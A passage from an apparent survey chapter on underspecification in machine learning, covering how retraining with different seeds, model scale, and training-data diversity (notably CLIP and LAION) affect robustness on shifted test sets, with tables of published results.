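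Liu and colleagues then gave the transformer exact coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. A third change led to Newton. When the time step Δt is short, Newton's law gives the next position r from the last two:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,r_t}{\|r_t\|^3}$$

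The final term is the effect of the sun's gravity, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. A transformer given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve. When Liu and colleagues limited the transformer to the most recent positions, fitting an ellipse became harder, and the model developed internal representations of the force.

The three changes are much weaker than a formula for the force of gravity, but they still supply knowledge about the kind of problem. The assumption that the near future depends only on the present state holds across much of physics, but the same short window would be a poor choice for a language model, which often needs a word from many pages earlier. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for, so they could tell when a change had worked.

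## Training the same model again with a different random seed

Researchers deliberately built ambiguity into the collages, mazes and simulated orbits. Retraining a model with a different seed is a way to look for ambiguity in data that wasn't designed to contain it. The seed is the number from which a computer generates the random numbers used in training, and it determines such things as a network's initial parameters and the order of the examples. Nobody chooses the seed with the task in mind, so if a behaviour changes with the seed, the data and the training method did not fully determine it.

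### How the comparison works

D'Amour and colleagues built a protocol on this idea. They retrain a model several times, changing only the seed or another small detail, and confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out scores, which places them all in the near-optimal set. They then stress-test each model and compare the results.

A poor average on a stress test doesn't alone indicate underspecification. If five copies of a skin-lesion classifier all score 90 percent on held-out images and 60 percent at a new clinic, the cause may be a structural conflict, like the one over surgical ink, or the new clinic's photographs may be harder to classify. But if they score 45, 55, 60, 65 and 85 percent there, the training data were compatible with a rule that works well at the new clinic and with others that don't.

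D'Amour and colleagues also check that the spread in stress-test scores is large compared with the spread in held-out scores, and that held-out scores don't predict stress-test scores. If the copies with the best held-out scores also did best on the stress test, they weren't really tied, and the developer could choose among them by held-out score. They also check whether the copies differ systematically or have just made chance errors on a limited number of images.

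Retraining with different seeds can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out, because a few dozen seeds sample only a small part of the set of near-optimal models. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, every independently trained network relied on the same simple feature, although other features predicted the labels just as well.

### Image classifiers at two scales

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network pretrained on a separate collection of 300 million images. One set of stress tests used heavily corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, such as pixelated ones. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives each group's average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between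 copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and the BiT copies' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on images with altered contrast. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on any type of corrupted image. Its rank correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet was moderate for BiT (0.47) and weak for ResNet-50 (0.22).

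BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 in every row, by as much as 41.5 percentage points for motion blur, so scale and broader data clearly improved robustness. They did not consistently reduce the spread between copies, which fell by two-thirds on pixelated images but more than doubled on ObjectNet and on images with altered contrast. Some of the increase for contrast may have arisen because the ResNet-50 copies failed on nine images in ten, which left little room for their accuracy to differ. That explanation works less well for ObjectNet, where ResNet-50 got about a quarter of the images right.

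Scale looks more effective when measured by how often two copies of a model give different answers. On ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51 percent of the images, and pairs of BiT copies on 25 percent. But disagreement fell proportionally more on ordinary images of the same kinds of object, from 24.5 to 9.4 percent. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the improvement still available on unfamiliar data. These figures are consistent with that, though two models that differ in size, pretraining data and training recipe can't establish a trend.

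All 30 BiT copies also started from the same pretrained network. They differed only in the fine-tuning seed and in how the researchers set the initial values of the new parameters. The comparison therefore leaves out any variation from repeating the pretraining, and may understate how much BiT's behaviour depends on chance.

### Eye scans, skin types, genes and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues found similar spread in models for practical tasks, although the evidence is uneven. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on ordinary test images. In a statistical test that allowed for the smaller number of new images, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.7 percent. Two of the copies estimated the probability of disease about equally reliably for every camera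 type in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly for the new one.

The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was larger than sampling noise would readily explain for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). With four independent tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

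Underspecification also affects much simpler models. A polygenic score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, usually by adding up a weight for each. Many variants almost always occur together, so researchers group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by varying which variants they kept. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in a large health study, but differed far more in accuracy for participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two populations was only 0.135.

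For language, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then tested whether the models rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the real percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. In a separate task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. Earlier researchers had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model. Accuracy and stereotyping were only weakly related, so a developer could have chosen a model with weaker stereotypes without giving up accuracy.

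### How equal errors can point in different directions

The network with random first-layer weights that D'Amour and colleagues analysed helps to explain these results. They found that the predictions of two such networks differ about as much as their equal error allows. A simpler linear model shows the geometry. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of d independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a trained model has the right weights plus an error vector e. Its mean squared error on ordinary inputs is ‖e‖². Adding a fixed vector s to every input changes this to

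$$\|e\|^2 + (e\cdot s)^2$$

If s points in the same direction as e and has length √2, the error triples. If a second model's error vector has the same length but is at right angles to e, its product with s is zero and the shift doesn't increase its error. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 80 inputs, the shift that triples the first model's error raises the second's by about 2.5 percent on average. The shift is small compared with a typical input vector, which has a length of about 9.

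Held-out error measures the length of the error vector e but not its direction. A shift such as a new camera or pixelated images may happen to align with some copies' errors more than with others', even though nobody designed it to harm a particular network.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) report the widest spread, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

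McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies relied on shared words to judge if one sentence follows from another. This shortcut works well on ordinary examples, where a sentence that reuses another's words often does follow from it. It fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples like this, the copies' accuracy averaged 19 percent and ranged from 0 to 66 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

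*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research which found that the more successful copies and the failing ones lay in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of good parameter settings separated by worse ones. Once training has entered one basin, small adjustments that keep the loss low are unlikely to move the model into the other.

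McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated as well. D'Amour and colleagues repeated it for their five BERT models and found that the pretraining seed also affected results on this test and many others. Success on one kind of stress test was usually a poor predictor of success on another, so a developer who picked the copy that best handled word order could not assume it would also handle spelling mistakes well.

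McCoy and colleagues attributed the spread to the many solutions that a learner with a weak inductive bias is equally likely to reach. They proposed either strengthening the bias or using training data that represent more linguistic phenomena. Since the second remedy changes only the data, their results don't show that researchers must build grammar into the model.

### How much of the spread is noise

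Some differences between runs reflect luck with particular test images, not better models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy on the 10,000 test images. He then split those images into two halves. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage came from the particular images in the first half.

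Jordan explained this by treating each test image as a biased coin. If a share εᵢ of the copies gets image i wrong, and an error on one image does not make errors on others more likely, the variance in a copy's error rate over n images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For CIFAR-10 this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The square root of the difference between their squares estimates how much the copies really differ. It is about 0.03 points, which is negligible for almost any purpose.

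This is a serious objection to treating every difference between runs as evidence of underspecification, especially in small stress tests such as those for single skin types. But Jordan's finding also supports part of D'Amour and colleagues' argument, which depends on copies of the model having almost the same true accuracy on the training distribution.

Jordan found that when the test distribution changed, the variation reflected real differences in accuracy as well as noise. Among 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. With that much variation on sketches, the best and worst of 50 copies would differ in true accuracy by more than a point on average. He did not know what causes the variation.

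D'Amour and colleagues had reached a similar result by comparing the observed spread with the spread expected if errors were distributed randomly among the copies. Chance could explain the spread on ordinary images but not on ObjectNet. A small sample can't explain the results on corrupted images either, since these are altered versions of the ordinary test images and there are just as many of them. Chance is an even weaker explanation for the BERT results. If a test had only 100 sentences and errors were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far too small to explain a range from 0 to 66.

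The size of the real differences therefore depends on the stress test. A quarter of a point on sketches would hardly matter to most developers, but the differences in how BERT handles word order would. The differences between seeds can also depend on the dataset when researchers measure something other than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often it can be proved that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter a network's answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.966, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation was as low as 0.311.

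### Whether the spread shrinks as models grow

Repeated pretraining of language models gives more direct evidence about size. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all on the same 300 billion tokens. Runs of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two at the largest size that became unstable during training. The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Their final agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a value of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time.

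Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that these models assign to the next token. For two models p and q, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s} p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where s runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the models make identical predictions. Early in training, the copies mostly predicted common words and were very similar. As they began to use context they grew apart, although each was getting steadily better at predicting the text. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

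This supports the view that scale reduces the spread, at least on text like the training data and at these small sizes. But for rare tokens, the copies differed more at the end of training than at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the copies differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of".

When the training data are ambiguous, results can vary more between seeds in a larger model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the grammatical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule based on word order. The models were then tested on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Across 80 seeds, three-layer models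 clustered around 70 percent because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. The additional layers made each model more consistent, but the seed still affected which rule it followed.

Zhao and colleagues argue that scale often changes the probability that a run learns a rule. If a share p of runs scores 100 percent and the rest score 0, the standard deviation between runs is

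$$100\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The spread between runs is 0 when no run learns the rule, 50 points when half of them do, and about 10 points when 99 percent do. It can therefore rise and then fall as models grow, so a comparison of only two sizes may show either an increase or a decrease.

Their experiments on addition follow this pattern. Models trained on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40 digits. One-layer models of every width were perfectly accurate at the trained lengths but never succeeded on the longer sums. Some of the somewhat larger models succeeded and others failed, while most of the largest succeeded. Zhao and colleagues also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, and trained the models further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies of the version with 500 million parameters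 relearned the answer format and others did not. All 80 copies of the version with 1.5 billion parameters relearned it from the same mixture, but some failed when the mixture contained fewer questions.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) also finds most of the variation near the limit of what a model can learn. Its generative models were trained on data that obey a parity rule, which concerns whether a group of bits has an odd or even number of ones. With groups of four, repeated runs learned the rule at nearly the same time. With groups of six, two of three runs of a diffusion model learned it from 4,096 examples, while the other increasingly memorised the data. With 65,536 examples, only one of three runs learned the rule. Three runs are too few to show that the extra data made things worse, but the larger dataset did not make success reliable.

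Repeating a full pretraining run is too expensive for the largest models, so there is little evidence above a few billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters, about seven times the largest size in PolyPythias. Average scores varied by only 0.5 points, and scores on a grammar test by 1.6. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reports results from ten models with 7 billion parameters, each trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that out-of-distribution performance can still fluctuate substantially at larger scales.

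Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute, and some results go against the idea that larger models are more stable. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) reports that the fine-tuning seed caused more variance in larger models. Jordan likewise found a real standard deviation of 2.08 points for the large version of BERT and 0.21 for the base version when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But those copies also differed on ordinary test data, which indicates unstable training rather than models that perform equally well on that data. Earlier researchers had suggested remedies such as training for longer in smaller steps.

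*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, that researchers fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek. All three copies always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. However, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. The seed also affected accuracy more than any change to the data or the training recipe. The model sends each token through only some of its parts, and the researchers could not tell whether this design had amplified the variation. Even so, the three runs show that one training procedure can determine some behaviours of a large model almost completely while others vary with the seed.

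### When every run learns the wrong rule

Even if larger models did agree on every stress test, they might all have learned the same unwanted rule. Models that differ only in their seed have the same data, architecture and training algorithm, so they also share most of their inductive bias. If that bias strongly favours scenery over shape, the model will classify a pigeon on a pavement as a car whatever the seed.

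None of the 100 copies of BERT scored above 4 percent on passive sentences such as "the student was stopped by the doctor", where they had to recognise that the student did not stop the doctor. Because the copies scored so similarly, retraining alone would have suggested that the data determined the rule very well here. Only the labels on the test sentences showed that the rule was wrong.

Runs can also all make the same mistake temporarily during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows nine of the PolyPythias runs with 160 million parameters, which differ in overall seed, data order or initial parameters. Partway through training, all nine did worse than chance on sentences that repeat a name, averaging 27.7 percent accuracy. Replacing the second occurrence with a different name moved every run towards the right answer, which indicates that the repetition had pushed them all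 towards the wrong one. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly found that agreement between their runs peaked early, at about 0.7, and suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on large sets of test questions and finds that pairs often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but developers who compare models to find the remaining ones may have fewer disagreements to investigate.

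A related problem arises when a vague request for computer code has several reasonable meanings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests whether a coding model's answers vary when researchers remove information from a task description. The researchers sample the same model repeatedly instead of retraining it. The answers varied more on average, but on one benchmark, between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of the incomplete descriptions, depending on the model, still led to ten programs that all behaved alike. A tool that asked for clarification only when the programs differed would not have asked about these descriptions.

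## Scaling studies on naturally changed test data

To measure the effects of model size and training data, which stay fixed when a model is retrained with new seeds, researchers collect many models that differ in both and run two tests on each. The ordinary test uses held-out images from the same source as a standard training set. The changed test uses the same labels, but its images come from other photographers, other cameras, or artists who drew the objects. If scale leads models to better rules, scaled-up models should do better on the changed test than their ordinary scores would predict.

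Researchers call such a change natural if nobody has altered the images, which excludes blur, noise and other damage added by computer. Success on one kind of test only weakly predicts success on the other. Among models with special training or extra data, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

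### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on ImageNet and several natural variants of it. One variant, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs that researchers collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. People label the two sets about equally well, but the models did worse on the new one.

To calculate effective robustness, let β(x) be the accuracy that standard models with an ordinary score of x typically reach on the changed test. The effective robustness of a model f is then

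$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

Suppose standard models that score 80 percent on the ordinary test usually score 68 percent on the changed one, and those that score 90 usually score 80. The scores of models A and B below come from an example by Taori and colleagues.

| | Ordinary test | Changed test | Expected on changed test | Effective robustness |
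|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 68 | +7 |
| Model B | 90 | 76 | 80 | −4 |

Model B gets slightly more of the changed images right, but a standard model with its ordinary score would do better still.

To estimate β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy to log odds and fitted a straight line through the standard models:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

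The expected scores in the table correspond to a = −0.33 and b = 0.78.

### The line and what moves models along it

This line explained 95 percent of the variance among the models on ObjectNet and, to the nearest percent, 100 percent on ImageNetV2. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models on a wider range of tasks, including recognising land use in later satellite images and animals at new camera sites. On nine of ten pairs of tests, a line explained between 94 and 99.7 percent of the variance. Even old methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours followed the same line as neural networks. Domain adaptation theory would have allowed far more scatter.

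Such a tight line is good evidence for scale. Models with the same ordinary score also have nearly the same changed score, so any remaining ambiguity among them has little effect on these particular tests. Progress on the ordinary test also carries over to the changed one. On the line in the example, raising the ordinary score from 80 to 99 percent would raise the changed score from 68 to 96 percent. However, errors would fall by a smaller proportion on the changed test. The model would make 1.6 times as many errors there as on the ordinary test when its ordinary score is 80 percent, and 3.7 times as many when it is 99 percent.

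Scaling in the narrow sense moved models along the line, not above it. Miller and colleagues varied model size, training length and the amount of data, using random subsets of between 1 and 80 percent of a training set, and all the resulting models stayed on the line. Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets containing as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet's images, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. They warned that they had not tested subsets larger than ImageNet, and that extra data might begin to improve robustness only once ordinary accuracy is close to its ceiling.

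Models with other training data sometimes rose slightly above the line. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on 11,000 categories instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. A network trained on Google's collection of 300 million images had −0.23 points, so quantity alone was not enough. Most of the 86 models that used a special method for robustness gained little or nothing.

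Larger models also rely more on shape. Researchers test this with images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In 2023, a team at Google reported that its 22-billion-parameter vision model, ViT-22B, chose the shape over the texture 87 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent for people and 20 to 30 percent for most earlier models. The team had not built in a rule about outlines, but it had trained the model on about four billion images, so the result doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data.

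### CLIP's gain in robustness

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web, brought a much bigger rise in effective robustness in 2021. CLIP learns to match each image with its caption. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the best match. It can therefore classify ImageNet's images without training on ImageNet's labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

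*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on seven naturally changed test sets. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these sets by up to 75 percent. This is some of the best evidence that scale can help with unfamiliar conditions, since CLIP was trained without information about what would change.

Most of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using over a million labels from ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on the changed tests fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and by 3.8 points on ObjectNet. Of the changed tests, only ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, showed a clear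 gain. Radford and colleagues raised the possibility that the classifier had learned spurious correlations specific to ImageNet.

Giving CLIP a little written knowledge about each test did help. Radford and colleagues first used ImageNet's category names for every test, then translated the answers into that test's categories. When they used each test's own category names instead, average effective robustness rose by 5 points, mostly because of large gains on a few tests.

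CLIP did poorly on images unlike those in its training data. It classified only 88 percent of handwritten digits correctly, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. When Radford and colleagues searched the 400 million training images, they found almost none that resembled the digits.

### What caused the gain

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate them. To test whether language, the obvious explanation, made CLIP more robust, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model to match these photographs with their text and another to predict the usual labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's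 robustness.

In the reverse experiment, they removed most of the language from a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP-style training does give robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's categories using 1.7 million images whose captions contained a category name. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the changed tests, while a model trained in CLIP's way on all the captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two models had similar effective robustness.

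Neither the wording of the category captions nor the training objective explained the gain. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of wording and found little or no effective robustness in models trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's. They relied on the earlier experiments with random subsets to assess the effect of the number of images. Radford and colleagues had already found that the size and architecture of CLIP models did not affect effective robustness.

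Fang and colleagues concluded that the cause was the more diverse training data. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use varied web images without labelling each one. The comparison with Google's collection supports the conclusion about diversity, since 15 million Flickr photographs raised effective robustness and Google's 300 million images did not. But the two studies used different networks and tests. On these measures, diversity matters more than quantity, but it is still unclear what the more diverse data had to contain.

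### Drawings in the training data

Web images include many drawings, so CLIP's training data may already contain images like those in a test made of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this with LAION, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images that researchers use to reproduce CLIP. They found that LAION contained near-copies of 3.1 percent of the images in a standard sketch test. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69 percent of the sketches with near-copies there, but only 35 percent of those with no similar image.

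They then removed the 8.3 million training images, out of about 200 million, that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was. Retraining CLIP without them lowered its accuracy on sketches only from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. Models trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would be expected to score about 14 percent on sketches. Close resemblance between training and test images therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage, which the researchers credited to the scale and diversity of its training data.

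However, this procedure removed sketches of dogs that looked like those in the test and left millions of drawings of other things. A year later, several of the same researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train programs that tell photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). At least 6.4 percent of the images in one of the collections pruned in 2023 were renditions.

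With these programs, they assembled 57 million images that were almost all photographs and trained CLIP on them from scratch. They compared this model with CLIP models trained on equally large collections that included renditions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on test sets they had also cleaned.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
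| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing under a quarter of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. Adding more photographs did not have this effect. At every size from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on photographs alone was only about 40 percent as accurate on most tests of renditions as a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

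Models that started with more photographs still needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Training on photographs alone gave the same effective robustness as training on the full mixture on changed tests made of photographs, such as ObjectNet. Web photographs vary much more than ImageNet's, which may be why they were enough for those tests.

These results help settle the case that the opening example left open, where varied data is gathered with no particular task in mind. Nobody collected LAION to teach sketch recognition, but it contained enough drawings to do so. A developer who uses such a collection may never need to know that drawings mattered. The experiments also suggest that scale helped mainly by covering the new conditions, so it should help much less with conditions that are rare on the web, such as the handwritten digits.

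### Size, breadth and filtering grow together

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could run these experiments because LAION is public. OpenAI has not released CLIP's own training images, and outsiders know even less about the data behind most commercial models. A company's newer model is usually larger than its last one and trained on a wider range of data that was filtered differently. If it does better on a changed test, outsiders can't tell from its scores alone which of these differences was responsible.

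Filtering a dataset can substitute for enlarging it. In the 2023 experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected the 100 million LAION images that most resembled six standard tests. CLIP trained on these images performed about as well as CLIP trained on twice as many. The selection used knowledge of what the tests contained, but a graph of accuracy against dataset size would not show that this knowledge contributed to the result.

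Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for a model like CLIP. ImageNet's test set is in-distribution for the standard models that define the line but not for CLIP, so both of CLIP's scores come from unfamiliar sources. Suppose fitting model A from the earlier table to the ordinary data raises its ordinary score from 80 to 90 percent and leaves its changed score at 75. Its effective robustness falls from +7 to −5, although it gets as many changed images right as before. Something similar happened when Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to ImageNet, so part of the apparent loss of robustness is a gain in ordinary accuracy that did not carry over to the changed images.

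A model may also have seen the test data, or data like it, during training. Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data and found a median overlap of 2.2 percent across 35 datasets, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But a search for copies does not detect other drawings in the same style, which mattered much more in the 2024 experiments.

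### Scores that move in opposite directions

On some tests, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data do not follow a linear trend. Miller and colleagues found no reliable trend on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, the level of guessing, to 95 percent at a new hospital. Neither averaging each type of model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but stronger alterations to the training images reduced it.

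Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on the original and changed test data can even move in opposite directions. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained the final classifier of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the networks, classifiers with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. This pattern was much clearer when they added classifiers trained to differ from one another, the method they had earlier used on the collages. They also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

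A small calculation shows how both patterns can arise. Suppose shape gives the right label for 90 percent of images on both tests, while scenery gives it for 95 percent on the ordinary test and 5 percent on the changed one. If a model follows scenery on a share q of the images and shape on the rest, its scores in percent are

$$\text{ordinary} = 90 + 5q, \qquad \text{changed} = 90 - 85q$$

As q rises, the model loses 17 points on the changed test for each point it gains on the ordinary one. But if q stays the same and the model gets better at recognising shapes, both scores rise. A comparison of many models could easily show the two scores rising together because the models differ mostly in general skill, even if each model relies more on scenery as it trains.

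This conflict is structural, like the one over surgical ink, so the model with the best ordinary score is the wrong one to choose. Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the pattern because they tested too narrow a range of models. When they kept only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Mislabelled data may also cause the pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual correlation, and they prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier.

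Some researchers argue that the line reflects the choice of tests. One explanation, which Teney and colleagues attribute to Mania and Sra, is that common benchmarks contain only mild changes. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks cannot measure reliance on spurious features because those features do not change in ways that hurt accuracy. They worked out when a test would penalise such reliance, and under those conditions the two scores should not have a strong positive correlation. A tight line would then suggest that the test is unsuitable for measuring this reliance. It could still help predict performance under the mild changes that a model often meets in use, but it would be little help in predicting how a model handles a pigeon on a pavement.

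CLIP also looks less robust on tests built around its own weaknesses. CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset of animal photographs, pairs a background on which a CLIP model did well with one on which it did badly, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. Other CLIP models also lost accuracy on the second background, whereas models trained on ImageNet were much less affected. Because the pairs come from a CLIP model's failures, this comparison favours the ImageNet models, just as tests designed around ImageNet's weaknesses may favour CLIP. Larger CLIP models and those trained on higher-quality data were less affected by the change in background.

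### Spurious patterns in vision-language models

Newer systems answer questions about images in ordinary language, so researchers can test many spurious patterns at once. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 such patterns. In one, an umbrella held in visible sunshine may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. In another, a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

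The researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o to identify errors that might come from a spurious feature, and people checked the results, which left 194. For each, the researchers generated ten images with the spurious feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 points.

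They then tested 15 models on the 124 original images, the generated images that contained the misleading feature, and ordinary questions from the same sources. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the models.

| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
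| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 23.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

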